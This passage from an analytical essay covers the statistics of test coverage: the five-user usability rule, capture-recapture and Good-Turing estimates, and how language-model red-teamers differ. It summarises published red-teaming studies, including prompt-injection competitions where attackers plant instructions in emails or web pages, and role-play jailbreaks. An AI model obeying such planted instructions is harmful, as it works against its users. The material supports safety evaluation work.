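| 46 | almost 100% | 80% | almost 100% | 61% |

By the formula, finding 80% takes six testers. It really takes 46.

The error always goes in this direction because of the shape of $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ testers all miss a problem. With five testers, a problem with the average $p$ of 0.26 has a 22% chance of being missed. Raising its $p$ to 0.5 lowers that chance by 19 percentage points, to 3%. Lowering its $p$ by the same amount, to 0.02, raises the chance by 68 points, to 90%. Hard problems therefore add far more misses than easy ones remove.

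Mathematicians call a curve with this shape convex, and the general result is Jensen's inequality. If $\bar p$ is the average of the detection probabilities $p_j$ of $N$ problems, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_j)^n \;\geq\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

The left side is the share of problems that $n$ testers miss, and the right side is the formula's prediction. They are equal with one tester. With two, the gap is the variance of $p$ across the problems, which is $0.24^2$ in the example, or about six percentage points. With more testers, the gap can grow much larger. Law and Hvannberg saw this pattern among their severe problems, where the formula's curve stayed above the curve from their data until they reached 14 users.

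Differences between testers make results vary more from one group to another, as they did in Faulkner's study, but they don't necessarily make the formula too optimistic on average. Suppose some testers find half of the problems and others find a tenth, but each tester is equally likely to find any of the problems. If a company picks testers at random and independently, the formula still gives the right average, because each new tester has the same expected chance of finding whatever remains.

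### Do repeated small tests solve this?

Nielsen's strongest practical argument for testing with five users is that the company will test again after fixing the problems. Nielsen calculates that a second group of five finds most of the 15% of original problems that the first group missed, leaving 2% unfound.

This calculation assumes that the leftover problems are as easy to find as the original ones. In the example above, the first group leaves 47 problems, and all but one or two are hard. A second group of five finds about six of the 47, or 13%, whereas the formula predicts 78%. After three groups, 37 of the original 100 problems remain.

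Repeated testing can still be the right choice because it lets the company improve the design between tests. Removing surface problems may also make some of the deeper ones easier to find. But the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how many of the original problems are left.

Another defence, used by Lewis and Sauro, is to apply the formula to one problem at a time instead of using an average. Jensen's inequality then no longer matters, and the famous rule applies only to problems that affect 31% or more of users.

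This answers the mathematical objection well. In the example, it correctly gives a 97% chance of catching each easy problem and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. But a company that doesn't know how many problems are hard can no longer use the result to calculate what share of all problems it has found. Sauro also warns that after 37 users have done the same closed task, new users will still run into new problems, each affecting less than 5% of people.

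### Problems that only some groups meet

A problem can also have a low average $p$ because it affects only one kind of user. Caulton argued in 2001 that combining different groups into one sample lowers the detection probability of problems that affect only one group. Suppose novices make up a fifth of a product's users, and half of them get stuck on a problem that affects no one else. Across all users, $p$ is 0.1. Five users chosen at random have a 41% chance of revealing the problem, while five novices have a 97% chance.

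Law and Hvannberg looked for this effect among their language groups. One severe problem was that the system accepted password-recovery requests with invalid usernames. One of the three English-speaking users noticed it, a rate of 33%, but the rate across all 17 users was only 6%. Nine of the 23 severe problems appeared in only one language group.

Those nine problems are weaker evidence than they seem. Five of them had only one finder each, so each could appear in only one group. Some of the other four could also have appeared in one group by chance, because three of the four groups had only three or four people. Law and Hvannberg acknowledge that small groups exaggerate the dilution, and they saw no sign of it when they averaged over all the severe problems.

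If groups do differ, the test needs users from each, and Nielsen considers three per group enough when there are three or more groups. With three groups and a $p$ of 0.31, the nine users would find 96% of the shared problems but only 67% of the problems confined to one group, because only three users could reveal those. Nielsen's advice therefore works best when the groups share most of their problems.

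### A curve that allows for hard problems

In 2008, Martin Schmettow proposed a statistical test for unequal detection probabilities, applied it to several published data sets and found that most violated the assumption of equal probabilities. The test is based on how many users found each problem. If every problem had the same $p$, these counts would follow a binomial distribution with variance $np(1-p)$. A larger variance suggests that some problems are easier to find than others.

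In Law and Hvannberg's test with 17 users, there were too many hard problems and too many easy ones for a single $p$ to explain. If every problem had a $p$ of 0.14, the number of users who found each problem should have a variance of about 2.0, but the variance was 3.4. There should also have been roughly 20 problems that only one user found and about two that six or more users found, but there were 41 and eight.

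Schmettow first used a beta-binomial model, which lets $p$ vary between problems according to a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. A later version assumes that the log-odds of finding a problem follow a normal distribution:

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ sets how easy the problems are to find overall, and $\sigma$ sets how much they differ in this. The share found after $n$ sessions is one minus the average of $(1-p)^n$ over this distribution. Since a detection matrix has no column for a problem that nobody found, Schmettow fits the model only to problems with at least one finder and then estimates how many were missed.

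Assuming a single $p$ for Law and Hvannberg's data implies that the 17 users missed about eight problems. Schmettow's model estimates that they missed 74, which means the test found only about half of the problems. Finding 80% would take 56 users under that model, compared with 11 under the original formula.

Law and Hvannberg found that the original formula closely matched their data when they averaged 500 random orderings of the users. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averaged curve shows the percentage of the 88 known problems found. It has to reach 100% at the seventeenth user no matter how many problems remain undiscovered.

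The new estimate of 56 users is also very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 37 to 165. Nobody has data on the problems that nobody found, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape assumed for that part of the distribution. Schmettow explicitly declined to offer 56 as a new rule, and recommends adding users until the estimated share of undiscovered problems falls below a target, rather than choosing the number in advance.

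### Products that can injure people

Rare problems matter more when they can injure someone. *Quantitative and Efficient Usability Testing in High Risk System Development* (Vos, 2011) tested a prototype infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids to a patient, with diverse groups of users. According to a figure Vos cites, infusion pumps are involved in 30% of the irreversible incidents reported in intensive care units and operating rooms. Many of the supposed causes are user errors caused by poorly designed interfaces.

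Schmettow's approach gives a reason not to use a fixed sample size for a product like this. A mistake that one user in 100 makes has only a 14% chance of appearing in a test with 15 users, even if those users reveal most of the pump's other problems. The number of additional users needed depends on how much the pump's problems vary in frequency, so it can't be taken from a figure on a website.

US regulators nevertheless borrowed such a figure. Borsci and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration's 2011 draft guidance on medical devices used Faulkner's study, which had tested a web interface, to recommend 15 users. That many users were supposed to find at least 90% of all problems, and 97% on average.

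The cost of missing a problem can justify a much larger test. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* calculates how much a manufacturer would lose from errors that testing failed to catch, then weighs the expected reduction in that loss against the cost of more participants. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, the optimal total calculated after testing 20 participants was 100.

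### Deciding while the test is running

Borsci and colleagues propose a practical way to decide whether to continue testing, called the Grounded Procedure. The evaluator first chooses a target, such as finding 80% of the problems, or 90–95% if safety is at stake. After the first few users, the evaluator tabulates who found what and estimates $p$ in several ways, including methods that correct for the overestimates small samples give. If the estimates show that the test has reached the target, the evaluator writes the report. Otherwise, the evaluator adds users and recalculates as far as the budget allows.

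Their example is a website prototype with a target of 80% and a budget for ten users. The first five users find ten problems, eight of which are singletons. The estimates of $p$ range from 0.08 to 0.24, so by the formula the test needs anywhere from six to 20 users. Borsci and colleagues then compare two possible sixth users:

| | After five users | After a "good" sixth user | After a "bad" sixth user |
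|---|---|---|---|
| Known problems | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Singletons | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Range of estimates for $p$ | 0.08–0.24 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Users needed for 80% | 6–20 | 6–10 | 7–16 |

The good user finds five known problems and one new one. The bad user finds one known problem and one new one. After the good user, even the most cautious estimate fits the budget of ten. After the bad user, it doesn't, and the company may have to tell its client that the test was too small. (Borsci and colleagues give the singletons as 27% and 64% of the known problems, but their tables show four and eight out of 11, or 36% and 73%.)

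The procedure is much better than a fixed sample size because it uses evidence from the product being tested. But calling the second user a bad investment is misleading, since both users added exactly one problem to the list. Borsci and colleagues suggest that a company may have recruited badly if its new users find only new problems. Such users are valuable because they show that the earlier group was missing things. A company that replaced them with people more like the first five would get more agreement between users but might learn less about its product.

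The procedure also returns to the original formula for its final decision, using one value of $p$ for all problems. The more cautious estimates reduce the error from averaging easy and hard problems together, but they don't eliminate it.

### What remains in dispute

Nobody in the debate now has a good case for a single sample size that suits every test. Nielsen limited the five-user rule to similar users, and Sauro limits it to fixed tasks and common problems. Borsci and colleagues accept five users only in some circumstances, such as when missed problems would do little harm or the users are known to have a $p$ of about 0.30 or more. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate detection probabilities from the product's own results.

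Researchers still disagree about how soon that estimate becomes useful. Lewis, quoted by Borsci and colleagues, thought practitioners could make a first estimate after two participants and an accurate one after four, for targets between 70% and 95%. Schmettow thinks such early planning is unreliable, given an interval of 37 to 165 users even after 17 sessions. The original formula gives narrower intervals, but they can be centered on the wrong answer. Schmettow has the better argument when problems differ widely in how hard they are to find, because the first four sessions mostly reveal the easy ones.

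The researchers also want different things from a test. Nielsen wants to find enough problems to improve the next version, and a short list of common problems is useful for that even if it is far from complete. Cockton and Woolrych are more concerned with what happens when a test misses a problem. They argue that people who have paid for a program will usually struggle on with a bad interface, but customers of an online shop can leave.

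## What does the overlap between testers say about failures nobody has found?

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in an area without counting them all. They catch some, mark them, release them and set traps again another day. If many animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. If few do, most of the population has probably never been caught. This method is called capture-recapture, and it can be applied to testing by treating each failure as an animal and each tester as a day of trapping.

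Suppose two red-teamers work independently. The first finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second red-teamer therefore found 30% of the first one's failures. If those 20 failures are typical, the second red-teamer also found about 30% of all the failures, so the 15 are 30% of the total. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the two lists and $m$ for the number of shared failures, the estimated total is

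$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

The two testers have found 29 different failures between them, so an estimated 21 remain that neither has found. Nielsen and Landauer's method for estimating $p$ from two evaluators uses the same idea. If each evaluator finds ten problems and four of them are the same, both methods give an estimated total of 25.

Capture-recapture is just as sensitive to matching. With five matches instead of six, the estimated total would be 60. With no matches, the formula divides by zero.

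### Which way the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a failure on the first list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the second. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the two testers' chances of finding failure $j$, and let $N$ be the true total. With a reasonably large number of failures, the estimate comes out at about

$$\hat N \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}}$$

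where the bars are averages over all the failures. If the same failures are easy for both testers, $\overline{ab}$ is larger than $\bar a\,\bar b$ and the estimate is too low. If each tester is good at finding what the other misses, $\overline{ab}$ is smaller and the estimate is too high.

Unequal difficulty can make the estimated total much too low. In the earlier example of 100 problems, half have a detection probability of 0.5 and half have one of 0.02. Two testers find 26 each on average and share about 12.5, almost all of them easy. The estimated total is 54, so the pair would seem to have found nearly three quarters of the problems when they had found about 40%.

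Specialisation makes the estimate too high. Suppose 50 failures concern privacy and 50 concern weapons. One tester finds half of the privacy failures and a tenth of the weapons failures, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 30, they share only five, and the estimated total is 180, when the true total is 100.

If a company picks testers at random, pairs will sometimes share a specialty, which offsets the overestimates from mismatched pairs. A team built to cover different areas has no such offset. Testers who swap tips will find more of the same failures, which makes the estimated total too low. This can cancel out the overestimates from mismatched pairs, so a plausible total doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

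### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have used this idea for decades. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to a 1972 proposal by Mills to plant fake defects in a program. If testers found half of the fake defects, they had presumably found half of the real ones. Critics replied that fake defects are much easier to find than real ones.

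In software inspections, several people read the same document and look for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use there to 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied it to design inspections in which the inspectors first searched on their own. They had no document with a known number of defects to check the estimates against, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. They did, but this is weak evidence because inspectors don't know what they have missed.

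Briand and colleagues had a better test, using two experiments at NASA in which software professionals had read requirements documents for systems such as a cash machine and satellite ground software. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects, which people had found earlier and the experimenters had put back. Six to eight professionals, working separately, inspected each document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from these inspectors and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the known number.

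The estimates were usually too low. With two inspectors, the median errors of three standard estimators were 36% to 52% below the true number. With three inspectors, they were still 28% to 34% below. Some of the other formulas did better on average but occasionally gave large overestimates, and the worst estimate with three inspectors was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

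They also tried scaling the estimates up by the average error in other documents. This brought the median error close to zero, but estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been about right became too high.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were too low, and blamed unmet assumptions. Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents with naturally occurring defects from a student project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

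Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they have found is simpler and may work about as well for that decision. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. However, inspectors' reasons for a guess are harder to check than a formula, and the median error can be zero even when some guesses are far too high and others far too low.

### The chance that the next finding is new

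A red team may care less about the total than about whether more testing would find anything new. The Good-Turing estimate answers this without a total. It puts the chance that the next finding is new at roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of singletons}}{\text{number of findings}}$$

The reason is that a finding that came in last would be new only if nobody else had reported the same failure. Such a finding is a singleton, so the share of singletons among all findings is the share that would have been new if each had come in last.

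Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain that this estimate slightly misjudges the chance that the next finding is new, because it describes a sample with one fewer finding. The average error is at most $2/(n+1)$ after $n$ findings, or about 3 percentage points after 69. This bound holds only if each finding is an independent draw from the same source. Red-teamers break this condition if they reuse a successful trick. One person who files the same failure 50 times adds 50 findings and no singletons, which makes the search look more complete than it is. It is safer to count each failure once per tester, as a detection matrix does.

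In Law and Hvannberg's test with 17 users, the detection matrix has 207 findings and 41 singletons, which are problems that only one user found. The chance that the next finding is new is therefore about 41/207, or 20%. Averaged over every possible order of the users, the seventeenth adds 41/17, or 2.4, new problems. An eighteenth should add slightly fewer.

### At least how many are missing

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the singletons and the failures that exactly two testers found to set a lower bound on the total. If $S$ is the number of distinct failures found, $f_1$ the number of singletons, $f_2$ the number with two finders and $n$ the number of testers, the bound is

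$$\hat N_{\text{Chao}} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The second term estimates how many failures no tester found. The estimate is about right if all failures are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, it tends to be too low, for much the same reason that the discovery curve flattens when problems differ in difficulty. The estimate is a lower bound only on average, so one from a small team can still be too high.

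The bound can also be far too low. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard failures, five testers find about 53 on average. Chao's formula adds only four, for a total of 57, because few of the hard failures appear in the counts.

The usual estimate of $p$, the average tester's share of the known failures, is too high in small samples, so a planner might try to correct it before using either formula. In an example MeasuringU gives from Virzi's test of an electronic calendar, three participants chosen at random found 25 problems, which gave a $p$ of 0.59, compared with 0.36 for all 20 participants. By the discovery formula, those three had found 93% of the problems, which implied a total of 27, but the full test found 40.

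James Lewis proposed a correction in 2001. With $\hat p$ as the uncorrected estimate, it is

$$p_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\hat p}{1+f_1/S}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\hat p-\frac{1}{n}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

The first half uses a Good-Turing adjustment, which lowers the estimate when many of the known failures were found by only one tester. The second half subtracts $1/n$, the average share of known failures each tester would find even if no two found the same one, and scales down the remainder. Borsci and colleagues note that the result is more cautious.

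For the three English-speaking users in Law and Hvannberg's study, who found 21 problems, the correction reduces $p$ from 0.40 to 0.13. This raises the estimated total number of problems from 27 to about 60, which is much closer to, but still well below, the 88 that all the users found between them.

The methods can be compared on the full set of 17 users:

| Method | Estimated problems missed | Estimated total |
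|---|---|---|
| Discovery formula with $p$ = 0.14 | 8 | 96 |
| Discovery formula with Lewis's corrected $p$ = 0.09 | 22 | 110 |
| Chao's lower bound | 38 | 126 |
| Schmettow's model with unequal problems | 74 | 162 |

Nobody knows the true number of missed problems. The estimates rise as the methods make more allowance for problems that are hard to find, and Lewis's correction still assumes the same $p$ for every problem. With identical data, the choice of method can change the estimate by a factor of nine.

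### Software testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these formulas to fuzzing, the automated search for inputs that crash a program. Inputs correspond to individual animals, and the program behaviours that inputs trigger correspond to species. An ecologist who has caught many insects wants to know how many species remain uncaught, and a security researcher who has run a fuzzer for a week without a crash similarly wants to know what the fuzzer has missed.

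Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a widely used image-processing library. He defined a species as the path an input takes through the code, together with whether the input caused a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next input had a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, AFL had found 95 paths only once, and the chance was below 1 in a million.

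AFL also displays the time since it last found a new path. This was a misleading sign of progress at both points, though many people would rely on it. At 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path about 18 minutes earlier, although the Good-Turing estimate implied a new one about every 90 seconds. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. A red team relies on the same kind of evidence when it stops because it had a quiet afternoon or continues because it found something that morning.

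No input crashed the library. Since a first crash would be a new species, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this approach doesn't depend on how the tests are generated. But as Böhme acknowledges, the guarantee covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them, so it offers little assurance against an attacker who builds an input by hand.

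The estimated totals were less steady. Chao's formula gives about 6,370 paths from the 12-hour figures and about 5,200 from the 24-hour ones. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The 24-hour display showed path coverage of about 98%, but AFL had by then found no more than 95% of the paths it could reach. One likely reason for the swings is that AFL, like human red-teamers, uses what it has found to decide what to try next, so later inputs aren't drawn in the same way as earlier ones. Even so, in tests on six programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimators had reasonably low bias and improved with more inputs.

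### Ten penetration testers on one network

Penetration testers are security professionals who attack a computer system with its owner's permission. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten of them attack a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each tester had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. They made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, and the 69 findings in total covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities.

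Two vulnerabilities account for many of the repeats. Eight testers found that they could take over Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer remotely. Six found a Dell management controller that still accepted its default password. Most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two testers.

Chao's formula uses the number of vulnerabilities with exactly one finder and the number with exactly two, and both depend on which findings one treats as the same vulnerability. The study lists each finding by title, and some titles are as vague as "Missing Authentication". One plausible matching that gives 49 vulnerabilities has 41 with one finder, four with two, and a few with three or more. If one instead takes as given the two vulnerabilities with eight and six finders, and assumes that every other vulnerability had at most two, then 39 had one finder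 and eight had two.

| | Matching by title | At most two finders for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons | 41 | 39 |
| Vulnerabilities with two finders | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that the next valid finding is new | 59% | 57% |
| Chao's lower bound on the total | 238 | 135 |
| Known vulnerabilities as a share of that bound | 21% | 36% |

The Good-Turing estimate hardly changes. After ten professionals have tested, more than half of the next valid findings would probably still be new. When the testers are placed in random order, the tenth adds about four new vulnerabilities on average, and a similar eleventh tester would probably add slightly fewer.

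Small changes in the data can move Chao's bound a lot because it divides by a very small number of pairs. For example, two testers reported directory listings, where a server shows its files to anyone who asks. Treating those as one vulnerability would lower the first estimate from 238 to 185. It is reasonable to conclude that the ten testers missed a lot, probably more than they found, but none of these totals is reliable enough to quote as the actual number of vulnerabilities.

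When findings are matched by title, any-two agreement is about 10%, within the 4% to 17% range for professional usability teams that chose their own tasks. The network had 8,000 machines, so testers could easily have looked in different places, which would push the estimated total up. But the two vulnerabilities that most testers found suggest that some were much easier to find than others, which would push it down. The counts alone don't show which effect is larger.

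The study also describes a vulnerability that overlap between these ten people could not have revealed. An older Dell controller on the network had the same default-password weakness as the newer one, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the human testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS, an AI agent that Lin and colleagues built, got in with a command-line tool that skips the browser's check. Neither formula can account for a failure that everyone on the team has almost no chance of finding.

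### What a red team can report

The Good-Turing estimate can be stated as, for example, "about six in ten further findings would be new if similar testers continued in the same way". This helps a company decide whether to continue testing, and it doesn't assume a fixed total number of failures, an assumption that is doubtful for a language model. The statement should include the number of testers, the time they had and the rule for deciding whether two findings match, since changing any of these could change the result.

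An estimated total needs more caution. With at least four independent testers, a report can give Chao's bound as a rough minimum, preferably as a range over reasonable ways of deciding which findings match. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* recommends intervals over single figures because they give more information. However, such an interval accounts only for random variation, and the whole interval can miss the true total if an assumption about difficulty or independence is wrong.

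Overlap between testers can't give a reliable upper limit on the number of undiscovered failures, because a model could have a thousand extremely rare failures and the testers would almost certainly find none of them. A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, provided the testers were free to look in the same places, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the model is safe to release.

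If a red team gives each expert a separate domain, it shouldn't use overlap to estimate the total number of failures across all domains, because the lack of overlap comes from the assignment. It could instead put several people on each domain and estimate each domain's total separately. Separate estimates also reduce the error from mixing easy and hard failures if difficulty varies less within a domain than between domains. Grouping similar defects this way improved the estimates in simulations of software inspections that Briand and colleagues describe.

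## How much do people who red-team language models differ in what they find?

Estimates based on overlap need a record of who found which failure. Most published red-teaming exercises instead report how many attacks people made and how many succeeded. Those counts show how unevenly people work and give some idea of who succeeds more often, but we can learn little from them about whether two people found the same failures.

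### A few people do most of the attacking

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. The workers chose their own topics and could continue after each set of five conversations. They made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them.

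A larger and more recent competition was at least as uneven. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts. The averages below are calculated from those approximate shares.

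| Exercise | Participants | Share of attempts by the top 50 | Average attempts, top 50 | Average attempts, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 80% | about 620 | about 28 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 88% | about 4,800 | about 79 |

Because some people made far more attempts than others, the search was much narrower than a reader might assume from the number of people who attacked the models (464), and individuals' findings are hard to compare. If one person made 60 times as many attempts as another, a difference between their lists isn't evidence that they think differently.

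Many people who sign up to red-team do very little. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which only 217 of 504 registrants solved any of the 11 challenges. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and estimated that 183 were active.

A large number of attacks can also come from a narrow search. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused the same template, changing only a word or two.

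### Do some people succeed more often?

Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each worker was with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that can separate differences between people from differences in what they attacked. In simplified form, it is

$$y_{ik} = \mu + u_i + \beta \cdot x_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the score of worker $i$'s $k$th attack, $\mu$ is the average score, and $u_i$ is how far that worker tends to be from the average. $x_{ik}$ covers the assistant's size, its safety method, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the website that supplied the worker, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the remaining variation. For the main estimates, the score is another model's rating of the assistant's most harmful reply, so it doesn't depend on how successful workers thought they were.

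Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. They plotted their estimate for each worker but gave no single figure for how widely the estimates varied. Allowing for these differences did not change their main conclusions about which assistants were harder to attack.

Workers chose their own topics, so a good score may not mean that a worker was more skilled. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language, so someone who preferred an easy topic could look like a better attacker. Adjusting for the harmfulness of the plan would remove only part of this advantage. A worker could also get a high score by repeating one successful template.

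Attackers and reviewers also did not agree very well on what counted as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.55 when they left out the attacker's rating and counted each attack as either a success or a failure. If red-teamers judge their own work, some of the difference in their success rates will come from how strict they are.

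The prompt-injection competition applied the same automated checks to everyone. The 50 participants with the most successes accounted for about 88% of all successes, and the 50 with the most attempts accounted for about 88% of all attempts. If these were largely the same people, they succeeded on about 3% of their attempts, much like everyone else, and found more because they tried more. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but the published figures don't show that these participants were more skilled.

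This comparison could hide large differences between individuals, since participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant. The organisers hid the models' names, but participants could still notice which ones were easier to attack. A very skilled participant who kept attacking the most resistant model might still have had a low success rate.

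Chance also contributes to the differences between participants, especially those with only a few successes. Outside the top 50, participants averaged about 2.5 successes each. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model, so a participant with one success could easily have had none.

### A contest with a clear ladder of skill

The contest in September 2025 gives better evidence about skill, because everybody faced the same 11 challenges. Entrants had to get hidden information out of an AI system or make it misjudge something. Of the 217 who solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest, 74 solved the hardest, and 72 (a third) solved all 11.

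These entrants could be ranked quite strictly by skill. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 124 entrants solved at least ten challenges. All of them tried the last challenge, and 73 solved it. Among entrants who solved fewer than ten, 46 tried the last challenge and only one solved it.

Exactly 52 entrants must also have solved ten of the 11 challenges, and 51 of them missed only the last. This is partly expected, because the last challenge was by far the hardest. But if success on each challenge had been unrelated to success on the others, only about 20 of the 52 would have missed the last, given how many people solved each challenge. People who could solve the hard challenges could nearly always solve the easy ones too, which was much less true of the usability evaluators in Nielsen and Molich's experiments.

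Persistence may explain part of the pattern, since entrants who gave up early solved fewer challenges and were less likely to reach the last one. The figures also leave out people who tried and solved nothing, because they are grouped in the contest data with people who registered and never took part. The real range of ability was therefore probably wider than the figures show.

A contest like this is designed to rank people, and it gives little evidence of whether they would find different failures if left to themselves. The organisers had chosen all 11 failures beforehand, so nobody could score by finding another. Some entrants solved the last challenge without using a feature that was part of the intended solution, but they got the same score as everyone else.

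### Do people find different kinds of failure?

According to Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic staff who tested the company's models informally found types of successful attack, including a class based on role-play, that were missing from the crowdworkers' dataset of 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers also never attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included computer programs.

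The telephone specialists similarly noticed problems that other usability specialists overlooked. The staff knew how the models had been built and trained, which may have given them ideas that a crowdworker was unlikely to have. But nobody recorded how long the staff spent or how many attempts they made, so the example shows that everyone in a large crowd can miss the same failure, but not how often this happens.

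The prompt-injection competition provides some evidence of how individuals differ. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes in wording. Four came from one person each, and the fifth from nine people. The most widely successful template, which came from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The competition might well have missed it without that person.

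The method of finding templates probably exaggerates how individual they were. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks with very similar texts, and one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. If two people worded the same idea differently, their attacks would have ended up in separate groups. When the researchers instead sorted attempts into 27 broad strategies, the average attempt used about four of them, and the most common strategy appeared in about half of all attempts. They did not publish a breakdown of strategies by participant. As with usability problems, people whose findings look very different in a narrow description may look alike in a broad one.

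Red-teamers can also find more varied attacks without succeeding more often. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tested this with an automated red-teamer that wrote attacks from the point of view of invented people. With personas of expert red-teamers, its success rate was 16%, about 45% higher than an existing method's. With personas of ordinary users, its success rate was lower than the existing method's. Both kinds of persona produced more varied prompts. A company that chose between them by success rate alone would have discarded the ordinary users and any failures only they could find. But the personas were sometimes stereotyped, and the researchers caution that they fall well short of real human experience.

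A later study with the same main title, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), let people write their own personas and then showed them attacks that a program generated. All of them were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have thought of those directions. The study was small, but it suggests that in a session people try only some of the ideas their background could give them.

### Three exercises and what users complained about

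The broadest comparison of topics comes from Google's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model. Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, these red-teamers received detailed instructions for each conversation, such as which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and, in some cases, which demographic group to target.

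Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with three other samples. One came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, one from a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, and one from ordinary users of a Google model, who had flagged conversations in which the model did something undesirable. A program sorted the conversations into 20 groups by similarity of meaning, and reviewers then labeled each group.

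The conversations were concentrated on very different themes. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Theme | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Account passwords and security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
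| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The last two themes account for over 40% of the conversations that users flagged, but only about 1% of the red-teamers' conversations. This is partly because red-teamers look for serious misuse, while users also complain about ordinary bad answers. The tests also had practical limits. For example, STAR's participants could not upload documents, so they could not have encountered failures caused by uploads.

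One way to measure the overlap between two exercises is to take the smaller of their shares for each of the 20 themes and add these up. Two exercises with identical shares would score 100%. The three pairs of red-teaming exercises score between 34% and 41%. Each exercise's overlap with the flagged conversations is between 30% and 45%, so on this measure the exercises resemble each other about as much as they resemble users' complaints.

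These percentages describe what people talked about, including in the many attacks that failed. The exercises also used different models, participants and instructions, so the people alone can't explain the differences. STAR's concentration on gender and race mostly reflects what its organisers asked for. The models' writing style may also have affected which conversations the program grouped together.

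Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions do not lead to broader coverage than detailed ones. The crowdworkers and DEF CON participants clustered in areas that nobody had specifically assigned, which supports this claim. However, STAR's three most common themes made up 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for the crowdworkers and 43% for DEF CON. Detailed instructions gave the organisers more control over where people looked, but by this count they did not make the search more even.

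### Does it help to belong to the group under attack?

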